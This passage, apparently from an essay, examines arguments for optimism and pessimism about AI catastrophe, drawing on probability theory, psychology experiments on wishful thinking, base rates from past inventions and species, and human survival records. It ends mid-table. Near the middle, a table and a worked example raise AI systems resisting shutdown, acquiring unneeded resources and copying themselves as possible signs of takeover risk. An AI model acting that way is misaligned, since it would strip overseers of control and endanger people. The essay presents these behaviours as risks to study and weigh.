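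Another option is to give a range, which is the basic idea of imprecise probability. A person applies Bayes' rule to every prior they consider reasonable. Suppose that in the testing example someone will say only that the prior chance of danger is between 5 and 40%. A clean result from the sensitive test lowers the range to 0.6 to 6.6%, while one from the insensitive test lowers it only to 4 to 36%. The difference between the tests is obvious even though the person never settled on a single prior. If they don't know which kind of test they have, the range runs from 0.6 to 36%, and the most useful thing to do is find out how sensitive the test is.

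Hahn and Oaksford say that probability ranges are a straightforward extension of ordinary probability as long as they are small, but ranges for AI are seldom small. A very wide range may also fail to settle what to do, because going ahead would be better at one end and stopping would be better at the other. A person who claims to know nothing, and gives a range from 0 to 100%, can never learn anything, because no evidence can move the endpoints of zero and one. Concluding from this ignorance that things will be fine would be the safe uncertainty fallacy.

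The other main objection is that an even starting point depends on how someone words the question, as in the bloxors example. Hahn and Oaksford's version is an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where the chance of drawing white seems to be one half, or one third if red and blue count separately. The same problem arises with measurements. Suppose a square garden has sides between 0 and 100 metres long. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the sides are under 50 metres, and therefore that the area is under 2,500 square metres. But if every area up to 10,000 square metres is equally likely, that chance is only 25%.

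In Davidson's report, for example, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if each year counts as a trial and 15% if he counts computing power instead. Both calculations assume the same facts about AI, and he can't choose between them from ignorance alone. He gives weight to both and published a tool that lets readers change the inputs.

Hahn and Oaksford accept that different descriptions give different answers. They reply that nobody can be ignorant about everything at once, since any opinion about the garden's sides commits a person to an opinion about its area. They add that evidence reduces the problem. If two people give a claim starting probabilities of one half and one third, then see evidence 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, they end up at 95% and 91%. If the evidence is only 1.2 times more likely, they end up at 55% and 38%, about as far apart as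 before. With the urn, they can keep drawing balls until they agree. Researchers can similarly run more trials to test how well a monitor catches sabotage. They can't run repeated trials of human extinction, so people will go on disagreeing about it partly because they started with different probabilities, and each of them should state their starting probability.

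## The view that optimism is needed because the alternative is unthinkable

Some optimists offer no starting probability at all. They hold that people must be optimistic about AI because the alternative is unthinkable. At least four arguments use roughly these words:

- A catastrophe would be too terrible, so we should not believe that one is coming.
- No other course is open to us, so we should go ahead with AI.
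- Believing in success helps to bring it about, so we should believe in it.
- We can hope for a good outcome and work for it without believing that it is likely.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the other three. The fact that an outcome is terrifying does not support an optimistic belief, but it is reasonable to hope and work for a good outcome without believing it will happen. Whether the arguments about available courses of action and the power of belief succeed depends on the facts.

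### An outcome too terrible to believe

Dreading an outcome doesn't by itself make it less likely. Dread can lead people to work hard to prevent the outcome, but only if they take the danger seriously. Someone who refuses to believe in a catastrophe because it would be terrible has no reason to try to prevent it.

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and the owner worries that he ought to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of this worry by reasoning that the ship has come safely through many voyages and storms, and that Providence will surely protect the families on board. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe, and he collects the insurance money when it sinks in mid-ocean.

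Clifford holds the owner guilty of those deaths because the man had "no right to believe" in his ship without better evidence. He thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The past voyages were some evidence, but an inspection would have given much better evidence, and the owner avoided one because he feared what it might show. An AI company that cites the good behaviour of its earlier models while avoiding a test that might go badly is in much the same position.

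### Do people believe what they want to believe?

The shipowner came to believe something because he wished it were true. Psychologists have studied how often people do this and found less of it than one might expect.

A correlation between what people want and what they expect doesn't show that wanting an outcome makes them expect it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) recounts that before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. But voters may have known things that made them both like a candidate and expect him to win, or they may have backed him because he seemed likely to win. Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling which outcome each participant has reason to want.

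Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. In four experiments, people gave that colour no higher a probability when drawing it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Other participants read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Details that made one side more appealing didn't raise its estimated chance of winning. There was a slight effect when readers would get a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular side won. In the last experiment, some participants would get a ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others if it didn't. Both groups judged such a move about equally likely, although a $20 prize for accuracy may have discouraged wishful answers.

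Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that wishes can affect which evidence people call to mind, but don't affect how probable an outcome seems once the evidence is in front of them. If so, an AI optimist or pessimist could reason well from a one-sided list of facts. Each would do better to let someone with the opposite wish add to the list.

Krizan and Windschitl reviewed the field and found that the result depends on what the experimenter asks. In a 1951 study, children drew from packs in which one card in ten had a picture. Almost half expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. The effect is smaller in adults. The table gives the pooled results, excluding the children.

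| What people gave | Setting | Participants | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of what would happen | Games of chance | 841 | The odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | 286 | Almost none (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A probability | Contests and other realistic events | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

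If 40% of people predict a card when they don't want it, odds 2.26 times as high mean that about 60% predict it when they do. When half the cards in a pack are marked, neither prediction has better support, so people may name the card they would like. If they have to give a probability instead, they can report the proportion of marked cards in the pack.

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe as they can for a card draw, so a later set of experiments is more relevant. In *Bias in Predictions and Likelihood Judgments*, researchers led people to favour one contestant and then showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race. Viewers' preferences biased their predictions of the winner more than their judgments of how likely each result was. People may therefore be less prone to wishful thinking when they estimate how likely AI is to turn out well than when they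 predict whether it will.

Apparent wishful thinking can come from attention rather than desire. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), people gave a football team a better chance if they would earn money from its victory. But drawing attention to a team without offering money also raised its estimated chance. People who constantly read about AI's benefits might likewise overestimate how likely those benefits are, whatever they want to happen.

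Most of these experiments offered people something to gain. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) threatened them instead. In four experiments, 1,116 participants had to say which of two patterns they had seen on a screen. One of the patterns carried a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within eight seconds, whatever the participant answered. On average, participants correctly identified the harmless pattern 78.0% of the time and the threatening one 69.7%. The gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

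Paying people much more for correct answers didn't reduce the gap in the first three experiments. In the fourth, they could find the answer by laboriously counting dots. Those who counted more often when the pay was higher became more accurate and less wishful. This suggests that telling people to be realistic about AI may achieve little unless they also have a way to test their beliefs that works better with more effort.

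This is the best experimental evidence that people avoid believing in what frightens them, and evidence about AI is ambiguous. But a shock in the next few seconds may produce a kind of anxiety that a distant catastrophe doesn't. Engelmann and colleagues also warn against using their effect sizes to predict what happens in other settings, and some of their participants showed the opposite tendency. Krizan and Windschitl found that people who stood to earn money from a teammate's success in a trivia contest were too optimistic about easy categories and too pessimistic about hard ones. So we can't assume that someone who badly wants AI to go well will overestimate the chance that it does.

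### Good news, bad news and a statistical dispute

Another well-known claim is that people accept good news more readily than bad. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, told them the average risk, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when their first estimate was above the average than when it was below.

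Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern can appear without any bias. Suppose a woman thinks that the average risk of a disease is 20%, and that hers is 10% because nobody in her family has had it. Researchers then tell her that the average is 15%. Since this is lower than she thought, she should lower her own estimate too, to about 7%. But researchers who compare the 15% with her own 10% will classify the news as bad and count her correct answer as a refusal to accept it.

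Shah and colleagues applied several corrected analyses to five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Sharot and a colleague replied that the effect survived further tests, and the dispute has continued. The experiments therefore can't support a confident claim that optimists about AI discount bad news, let alone that evolution has made everyone do so.

### From individuals to societies

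Results about individuals don't transfer directly to societies, because people learn from one another and institutions can correct or spread mistakes. A bias that is nearly absent in individuals can appear in a group. In *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert and Bloomfield, 2009), 32 students traded securities in groups of four. Each security's value depended on two random numbers, and each trader knew only one of them. When all four traders stood to gain from a high value, prices and the traders' estimates of the value were higher than when all four stood to gain from a low one.

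A second experiment helped to show why. People who knew the proportions in a pack of cards gave accurate probabilities but still bet more on the cards they wanted. Other participants had to work out the proportions from what the first group had done. Those who saw only the bets overestimated the chance of a desirable card, because they treated the bets as evidence of the proportions. Those who saw only the stated probabilities didn't make this mistake.

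Something similar could happen with AI if outsiders take enormous investments as a sign that the investors have good evidence of safety. Investors may be hoping for a profit while accepting a risk they would admit to if asked. It would help if investors published their probability estimates, because outsiders could then see what investors believe as well as what they have bet.

Opposing wishes can also cancel out in a market. Seybert and Bloomfield cite a market on the 1988 US election, where supporters of each candidate bought their own side's shares but had little combined effect on prices. This may not happen with AI, because nearly everyone wants it to go well. On the other hand, societies have regulators, insurers and rival firms with reasons to look for faults, and the groups of four students in the experiments had none of these. The experiments show that shared optimism can arise from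 behaviour even when individuals judge accurately, but they don't show how common this is in the AI industry.

### No option of standing still

The argument that no other course is available doesn't depend on anyone's fears or wishes. According to Cowen, most living Americans have known only a world in which the United States was dominant and technology didn't change radically. AI is now bringing radical technological change, and American dominance is under strain. He infers that there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". Since upheaval is coming anyway, he wants people to ask whether they will "at least get something for our trouble".

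He thinks AI has a lot to offer: cheaper intelligence, help with other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership. He sees no case for waiting while China takes the lead, and he doubts that governments could cooperate to slow AI down when they can't make the United Nations work.

Even if Cowen is right about stasis, many options remain. Companies can build AI quickly or slowly, and governments can demand more tests or fewer, or permit medical tools while forbidding superintelligence. To rule these out, Cowen would need to show that each is impossible or worse than going ahead at full speed. His comparison with a world already in turmoil doesn't show this, because if other dangers are growing, AI might help with them but might also add to them.

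He concludes that "we should take the plunge" and adds that we already have. But recommending the plunge makes sense only if there is still something to decide, in which case we have to consider the alternatives after all.

Cowen also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from the challenge of dealing with more intelligence. He wonders whether a society without the confidence to face it might perish with or without AI. This concern is serious because a society that refused every difficult technology might lose the skills and institutions it needs to deal with the next danger. People who favour caution should count that risk as a drawback of caution.

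But going ahead isn't necessarily the confident choice. A surgeon who waits for the scans before operating may be quite confident. A society that could test powerful systems, reject the dangerous ones and use the rest would show considerable competence, probably more than one that felt it had to accept them all. The claim that cautious societies decline is historical, and Cowen gives no cases to support it.

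### When belief helps to create a fact

Cowen's doubt about international cooperation could be self-fulfilling. If every government assumes that no agreement is possible, none will put much effort into negotiating one.

William James, in *The Will to Believe*, used this kind of case against Clifford. James, an American philosopher and psychologist, argued that people may let their hopes decide what they believe when a choice between two beliefs meets these conditions:

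- It is live, meaning that both beliefs seem possible to the person choosing.
- It is forced, meaning that there is no third way. Going out with or without an umbrella isn't a forced choice, because one can stay at home.
- It is momentous, like a place on a polar expedition, where a great deal is at stake and the chance may not come again.
- Evidence and reasoning can't settle it.

James says that in such a case, leaving the question open is also a decision and risks missing the truth. He reads Clifford's rule as an expression of the fear of being fooled, and asks what proof there is that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear".

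His strongest examples are cases in which believing something helps make it true. A few robbers can loot a trainload of passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before others join in. If the passengers believed that everyone would resist together, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

Suppose there are forty passengers and it takes ten to overpower the robbers. Acting makes sense for a passenger who expects at least ten others to act, and staying seated makes sense for one who expects nobody to. Either expectation comes true if every passenger holds it. Faith can move the group from staying seated to acting, but only if the passengers share it. A passenger who acts alone because he wrongly believes the others will join him gets shot. A company that slows down alone, trusting its rivals to follow,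 takes a similar risk.

James limits his argument. In dealing with nature, he says, we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and should keep an open mind until the evidence comes in. Whether a trained AI model is hiding its aims is such a question, since nobody's confidence will change what the model has already learned. Whether rival companies will honour a promise to test their models is more like James's example of the train, because their trust in each other can affect the outcome. His argument therefore gives some support to belief in a treaty, but little to the simple belief that the machines will be safe.

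It is also doubtful that anyone is forced to believe either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. A person can put the chance at 15% and believe neither. People may have to choose what to do, but that doesn't force them to adopt a belief. A patient can agree to an operation with a 30% chance of success because the other treatments are worse, and still think it will probably fail.

Krizan and Windschitl make a related point about control. A runner's wish to win can justify a higher estimate of winning, because it leads to harder training. Suppose the chance of winning is 10% without the training and 25% with it. A runner who will train should estimate 25%, and the wish doesn't justify an estimate of 90%. Similarly, work on AI safety can justify a more hopeful forecast to the extent that it is likely to succeed.

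### Does optimism improve results?

Many people think optimism is worth having even when it isn't accurate. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) gave people four scenarios about someone facing an uncertain outcome and asked what attitude would be best. The scale ran from extremely pessimistic to extremely optimistic, with "accurate" in the middle, and people generally recommended optimism.

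They may not have been recommending false beliefs, since "optimistic" can describe a mood or an effort as well as an estimate. In *Prescribed Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found the same preference when they asked the same question. But when asked directly about estimates of likelihood, participants generally didn't recommend making them too high. Most people seem to want others to feel hopeful and still estimate the odds accurately.

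Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether optimism helps as much as people expect. In one task, described by Human Resources Online, participants who were told they would do very well on a maths test did no better than the others. In another, participants looked for Waldo in crowded pictures. Overall, optimism made people persist longer but improved their performance less than observers had predicted. The British Psychological Society reports that people who predicted performance from several clues judged the importance of most of them quite accurately but gave optimism too much weight.

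Persistence is valuable in AI safety if a problem can be solved with more work, but harmful if it keeps a company attached to a failing method. A maths test also has fixed answers and a short time limit, so these experiments are weak evidence on whether optimism helps a research field over ten years, for example by attracting people to it.

Tenney and colleagues also found that people recommend more optimism for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making it. This seems sensible, and it counts against using optimism to decide whether to build superintelligence. A team that has chosen a safety project may benefit from believing in it, but the people deciding whether a system is ready for release need an accurate estimate.

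### Hoping and acting without believing

The remaining argument doesn't require believing that things will go well. Even Clifford accepts that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief. He adds that they can get the evidence they lack by acting and watching the results.

The philosopher Karl Popper called optimism a duty in this sense. In *The Myth of the Framework* he argued that the future is open and that everyone shares responsibility for it, so people should work for a better world instead of prophesying evil. The physicist David Deutsch takes a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge and that people can solve any problem unless the laws of nature forbid a solution. On this view, people who fail should look for the knowledge they lacked instead of giving up.

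Deutsch argues that problems are soluble, but he doesn't claim that people will always solve them in time. Timing matters here because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Someone could fully accept his argument and still think that a particular company will probably release a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it. His principle is a reason to research how to control such systems, and perhaps also to allow more time for that research.

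Nielsen applies a similar attitude to superintelligence. He came to fear that science and technology would eventually produce simple recipes for catastrophe that a small group could follow, and that superintelligence would bring them sooner. He proposes that someone who believes this can still have a "wise optimism", which means accepting the danger and setting out to overcome it. He compares foolish optimism to that of a person with cancer who decides to "choose optimism", denies the disease and carries on as before.

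Nielsen's wise optimism leads him to want society to speed up safety along with capability. He defines safety broadly, to include protections that companies have no commercial reason to supply and protections outside the AI systems themselves. Making AI obedient isn't enough, because a doomsday cult could still use a perfectly obedient system to do enormous harm.

He also disagrees that events are beyond our control, and says people are deciding together how soon superintelligence arrives. He allows that some discoveries might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to them. An optimist like him could therefore favour stopping some lines of research, which makes him hard to classify as either an enthusiast or a pessimist.

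Nielsen puts imagination ahead of prediction because he thinks forecasting encourages people to watch events instead of shaping them. Hope can get people to start working to overcome a danger, but they still need to know how large the danger is. Otherwise they can't tell whether ten more safety researchers would be enough, whether the whole project should wait, or when the work is finished.

### When extinction is the unthinkable alternative

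People who fear AI can similarly argue that because extinction is unthinkable, any probability of it, however small, justifies any measure that might prevent it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen complains that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Part of the argument is sound. An irreversible loss deserves great weight, and people don't need to think it likely before they take precautions. Many people who worry about AI also put the risk at 10% or more, so they don't need an argument from tiny probabilities. Russell's request for adequate safety measures, for instance, doesn't depend on such an argument.

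The argument fails because of the words "any probability" and "any measure". Suppose that enforcing a worldwide ban on AI research had a one in a million chance of starting a war that killed everyone. The rule would require the ban, to prevent extinction by AI, and also forbid it, to prevent extinction by war. Almost any major policy has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, so a rule that ignores the size of that chance can't be used to choose between policies.

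James discusses a religious version of this problem. Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God even if the chance that God exists is very small. James imagines a letter from a man who claims to be the Mahdi, a redeemer expected in Islam, and promises infinite happiness to his followers and darkness to everyone else. This argument has the same logic as Pascal's, but James's audience would feel no inclination to accept it.

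James explains this by saying that the claim is dead for them. That describes their reaction without justifying it, because a claim can be dead to one person and live to another, as the claim of AI catastrophe plainly is. People who make such claims owe us evidence that the danger is more probable than the countless others someone could invent, and that the proposed measure would reduce it. Cowen's concern for freedom then counts against the measure, and particularly heavily if the state would never give its new powers back.

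### Profit and a sense of mission

People on both sides have motives for making these arguments, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong. Company heads profit if the public is optimistic, and campaigners may owe their income, reputation and sense of purpose to the danger. James says that it doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from, or whether passion suggested it, as long as later experience goes on confirming it. Clifford's example of the shipowner supports the same point. The shipowner's greed and self-deception made him guilty, but whether the ship sank or floated didn't depend on them.

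Motives affect how far we should trust someone's word. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people a chart of an asset's past price and asked them to predict a later price. Those who would gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who would gain from a low one, and larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce the difference. If people with a stake in an outcome can be sincerely wrong even when they're paid to be accurate, their sincerity is weak evidence that they're right.

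Suppose a chief executive would express confidence in 95% of cases where a product was safe and 90% of cases where it was dangerous. These figures are so close that hearing the executive's confidence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the product's safety. A warning from a campaigner who would sound the alarm about almost any new model should hardly change it either. But if either of them produces a test that others can repeat, the result should count as much as the test is reliable, regardless of who paid for it.

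## What past inventions and past survival can tell us

An appeal to precedent is easier to test than an appeal to hope because it starts from past events. People have made many powerful inventions without killing everyone, humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, and many predictions of disaster have failed. These facts are evidence about AI, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases there are and how closely AI resembles them.

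### A hundred harmless inventions

The absence of human extinction after past inventions doesn't prove that the next one is safe. Suppose people have made a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none caused human extinction. Dividing zero by a hundred gives an estimate of zero for the chance that the next one will. But someone who had seen only one harmless invention would get the same estimate, and one case can't justify certainty.

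In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better answer, the rule of succession. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, its chance of happening in the next trial is:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no extinctions in a hundred inventions, the chance for the next one is 1/102, or about 1%.

Laplace treated the risk as an unknown number *p*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable before the first trial. If each invention had a risk of *p*, the chance of *n* harmless ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hundred inventions that is 37% if the risk is 1%, but only about 1 in 38,000 if the risk is 10%. The rule weights each possible risk by this chance and takes the average:

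$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The calculation assumes that every invention carries the same risk and that one invention's outcome doesn't affect another's. It also gives the first invention a 50% chance of killing everyone, which is as hard to accept as the 50% first-year chance of AGI that Davidson rejected. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) starts with more weight on risks close to zero or one, which would put the next invention's risk at about 0.5% after a hundred harmless ones. With a formula like Davidson's, a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 would fall to 1 in 1,100 after the same hundred inventions.

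A hundred harmless inventions are strong evidence against a risk of 10% per invention, but we can't use them to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Within the range below 1%, a person's estimate depends on what they believed beforehand.

How many inventions to count is also open to dispute. Nobody had reason to fear that the piano would cause human extinction, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff counts only inventions that might have seemed threatening in advance, and admits that the list is subjective. His estimates of the chance that such an invention causes extinction run from 0.6%, which his formula gives for 81 harmless cases, to 6.3%, which it gives for about seven. Seven cases are so few that, even if each had carried a 40% risk, all seven would have turned out harmless about one time in 36.

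Some of the trials aren't over, either. Nuclear weapons haven't caused extinction, but they still could, and the rule counts them as harmless already.

### When the newcomer is a species

The 1% figure applies to AI only if AI is like the other inventions. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander instead compares AI to a more intelligent species arising from a human-like one. By his count, this has happened about a dozen times, as when *Australopithecus* led to *Homo habilis* and then to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. For 12 cases out of 12, Laplace's rule gives 13/14, or 93%. The same formula can therefore give 1% or 93% for AI, depending on which past cases are used.

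Alexander uses this example to show how easily someone can find a frightening base rate, not as a careful count. An ancestral species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor, without anything killing it off. Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors and left some of their genes in people alive today. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, say that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, which is a much weaker claim than 12 out of 12.

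Freitas-Groff looks more widely at what happens to existing species when a more capable one arrives. He includes the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their lands, and the island birds that invasive mammals exterminated. His estimates of the share of species lost range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted average is 6.7%, but their weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, is 0.5%, because a few very small estimates lower it. Even people who agree to compare AI with a new species can therefore reach very different estimates.

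Most animal species that lost out to humans survived, but with less land, less food and smaller populations. Freitas-Groff therefore separately estimates how much of humanity's present resources superhuman AI would control, and his comparisons give a range of 5 to 60%. His range for extinction by 2070 is lower, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe can be either extinction or a permanent loss of control, so he places its probability between the two ranges.

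### Reference class tennis

When one person says "no invention has ever killed us" and another answers "more intelligent species replace less intelligent ones", they are playing what LessWrong forum members call "reference class tennis". Each answers the other's base rate with a new one, without explaining why their own cases are the better guide.

The name "reference class tennis" comes from a dispute about how far to trust the "outside view", which means forecasting from similar past cases while ignoring the details of the current one. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment with students planning their Christmas shopping. Those who pictured how, where and when they would do it expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the detailed plans had only made the forecasts worse.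 The economist Robin Hanson concluded that people should also forecast the distant future by finding a class of similar cases. Yudkowsky replied that this would lead to reference class tennis. He trusts the method for shopping, where a new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another, but he thinks that choosing one class out of a hundred for AI amounts to assuming the answer.

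The chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will reach 80 differs depending on whether an insurer compares him with men of 60, with smokers or with runners. Using a narrower class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the man. Philosophers usually treat this reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other leading accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. A person who says "33% is simply how confident I am" must still have decided which facts about AI to rely on and how much each matters.

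Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone predicting outcomes for many individuals at once, as a hospital might for its patients. The same tools can't solve it for a single individual. Transformative AI will arrive once, so nobody can check a forecast of its outcome against thousands of other cases.

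According to *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised people to look at the statistics for more than one class when a case belongs to several. If the results agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". Freitas-Groff takes a similar view of AI. He calls his exercise rough, but says it at least shows which comparisons a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above one half, though people should be more worried the more weight they give to what humans have done to other animals.

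### Choosing by shared mechanism

We can start by asking why earlier inventions were harmless and why some species displaced others, then ask which of those causes are present in AI.

A plough or a power station does only what people make it do, and they can stop using it. When it fails, the damage is usually local, and survivors can learn from it. A new species pursues its own ends, competes with existing species for land and food, and reproduces whether or not they want it to. The table lists evidence of these differences that researchers can look for.

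| Possible cause of the past outcome | Where it operated | What to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| People decided how to use it and could stop | Inventions | Whether systems accept correction and shutdown when they could resist |
| Failures were local, and people learned from them | Inventions | Whether one failure could affect everyone before people could respond |
| The newcomer competed for what others needed | Species | Whether systems acquire money, computers or access that their tasks don't require |
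| The newcomer multiplied by itself | Species | Whether systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running |

We can test a proposed cause by comparing cases within the same class. If competition with humans is what harms other species, animals that humans find useful should do better than their wild relatives. Cattle and chickens have become extremely numerous, as this predicts. But they have no control over how they live, and a similar future for humanity would still be an existential catastrophe.

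Freitas-Groff points out that instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking, should also hold for existing intelligent species. Species are therefore a relevant reference class for anyone who relies on that idea. But developers choose what to train an AI system on and can discard a version that behaves badly, whereas *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*. This control is a good reason to give weight to past inventions, as long as training works.

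A system may also resemble one class now and the other later. A system that answers questions when asked has much in common with earlier tools, but their history is a worse guide to a successor that runs a company for months with little supervision. And a class chosen for one question may be wrong for another. The history of electricity may show how slowly firms will adopt AI, but not whether AI will follow their instructions.

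### Giving weight to both

Nobody has to choose one class and throw the other away. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will behave like earlier inventions, with a 1% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it will behave like a more capable species, with a 90% risk. The total risk is:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.099$$

That is about 10%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the comparison that the person thinks is probably wrong. Finding that inventions are ten times safer than the person had thought would lower the total only to about 9%. The weights matter much more:

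| Chance that AI behaves like a more capable species | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 45.5% |

To keep the total risk below 2%, a person who accepts the two risk figures must be about 99% sure that AI belongs with past inventions. Both sides already agree that no invention has ever killed everyone, so repeating this doesn't justify that confidence. The optimist needs evidence that AI belongs in that group.

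Such evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers find that AI systems resist shutdown in a particular way, and that this is five times as likely if AI behaves like a rival species as it is if AI behaves like an ordinary invention. The odds that AI behaves like a rival species then rise from 1:9 to 5:9, which raises that weight from 10% to 36% and the total risk to 33%, the figure Alexander gave. If systems accept shutdown even when they could easily resist, the weights should move the other way.

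An optimist can also challenge the 90% figure. Replacing it with Freitas-Groff's weighted average of 6.7%, while keeping the original weights, lowers the total to 1.6%. The optimist can therefore give the species comparison some weight and still argue that new species are less deadly than Alexander's dozen cases suggest.

### What long survival shows

Some people appeal to humanity's record of survival instead of the record of its inventions. *Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, eruptions and plagues for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes.

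They assume a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then:

$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}$$

If the yearly risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be only about one in a million. A rate that high is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would give a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the evidence against it is weaker. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, makes the limits on the yearly risk about ten times stricter.

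| Record of survival | How strongly it counts against a higher risk | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Almost conclusively | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Moderately | 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Moderately | 1 in 870,000 | About 1 in 8,700 |

The method covers natural dangers that nobody has identified yet, since any of them could have ended humanity's record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their result against other evidence. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, well within their limits for *Homo sapiens*. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. One estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years,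 but such eruptions needn't threaten everyone. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Our ancestors didn't live with nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from their survival how safe those weapons are. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Even if only one in a thousand nuclear wars would kill everyone, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the loosest limit in the table.

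People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which is moderate evidence that the risk of extinction from them is below about 1 in 35 a year. That still allows a very high risk. We have no such record for transformative AI, so the same method sets no upper limit on its risk. Someone who cites 200,000 years of human survival as a reason not to fear AI is relying on a record of a different kind of danger.

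Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks of extinction are probably greater than natural ones, though they say this conclusion relies much more on speculation. Their estimate of the natural risk is low enough that a forecaster who expects catastrophe has to point to something new, rather than argue that humanity must be fragile because extinction is common in nature.

### The anthropic shadow

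One objection to using survival as evidence at all is that anyone who studies the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be here to study it otherwise. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this "shadow" over the data leads people to underestimate the most destructive risks. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look.

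Ćirković and colleagues imagine a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Suppose 1,000 planets face this risk. On 500 there is no eruption and the inhabitants live. Of the 500 with an eruption, 50 have survivors. So 550 planets still have people, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. For events that kill everyone, they conclude that we should place no confidence in estimates from history.

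Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that the survivors see fewer eruptions than the true risk would lead them to expect. But their survival is also evidence that they don't live on a dangerous planet, and he argues that the two effects cancel out, so the survivors don't need to raise their estimate of the risk.

An example with 100,000 dangerous planets and 100,000 calm ones shows how. In each of ten periods, the chance of an eruption is 50% on a dangerous planet and 10% on a calm one. Each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors.

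| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited after ten periods | 253 | 38,942 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 98 | 3,874 |

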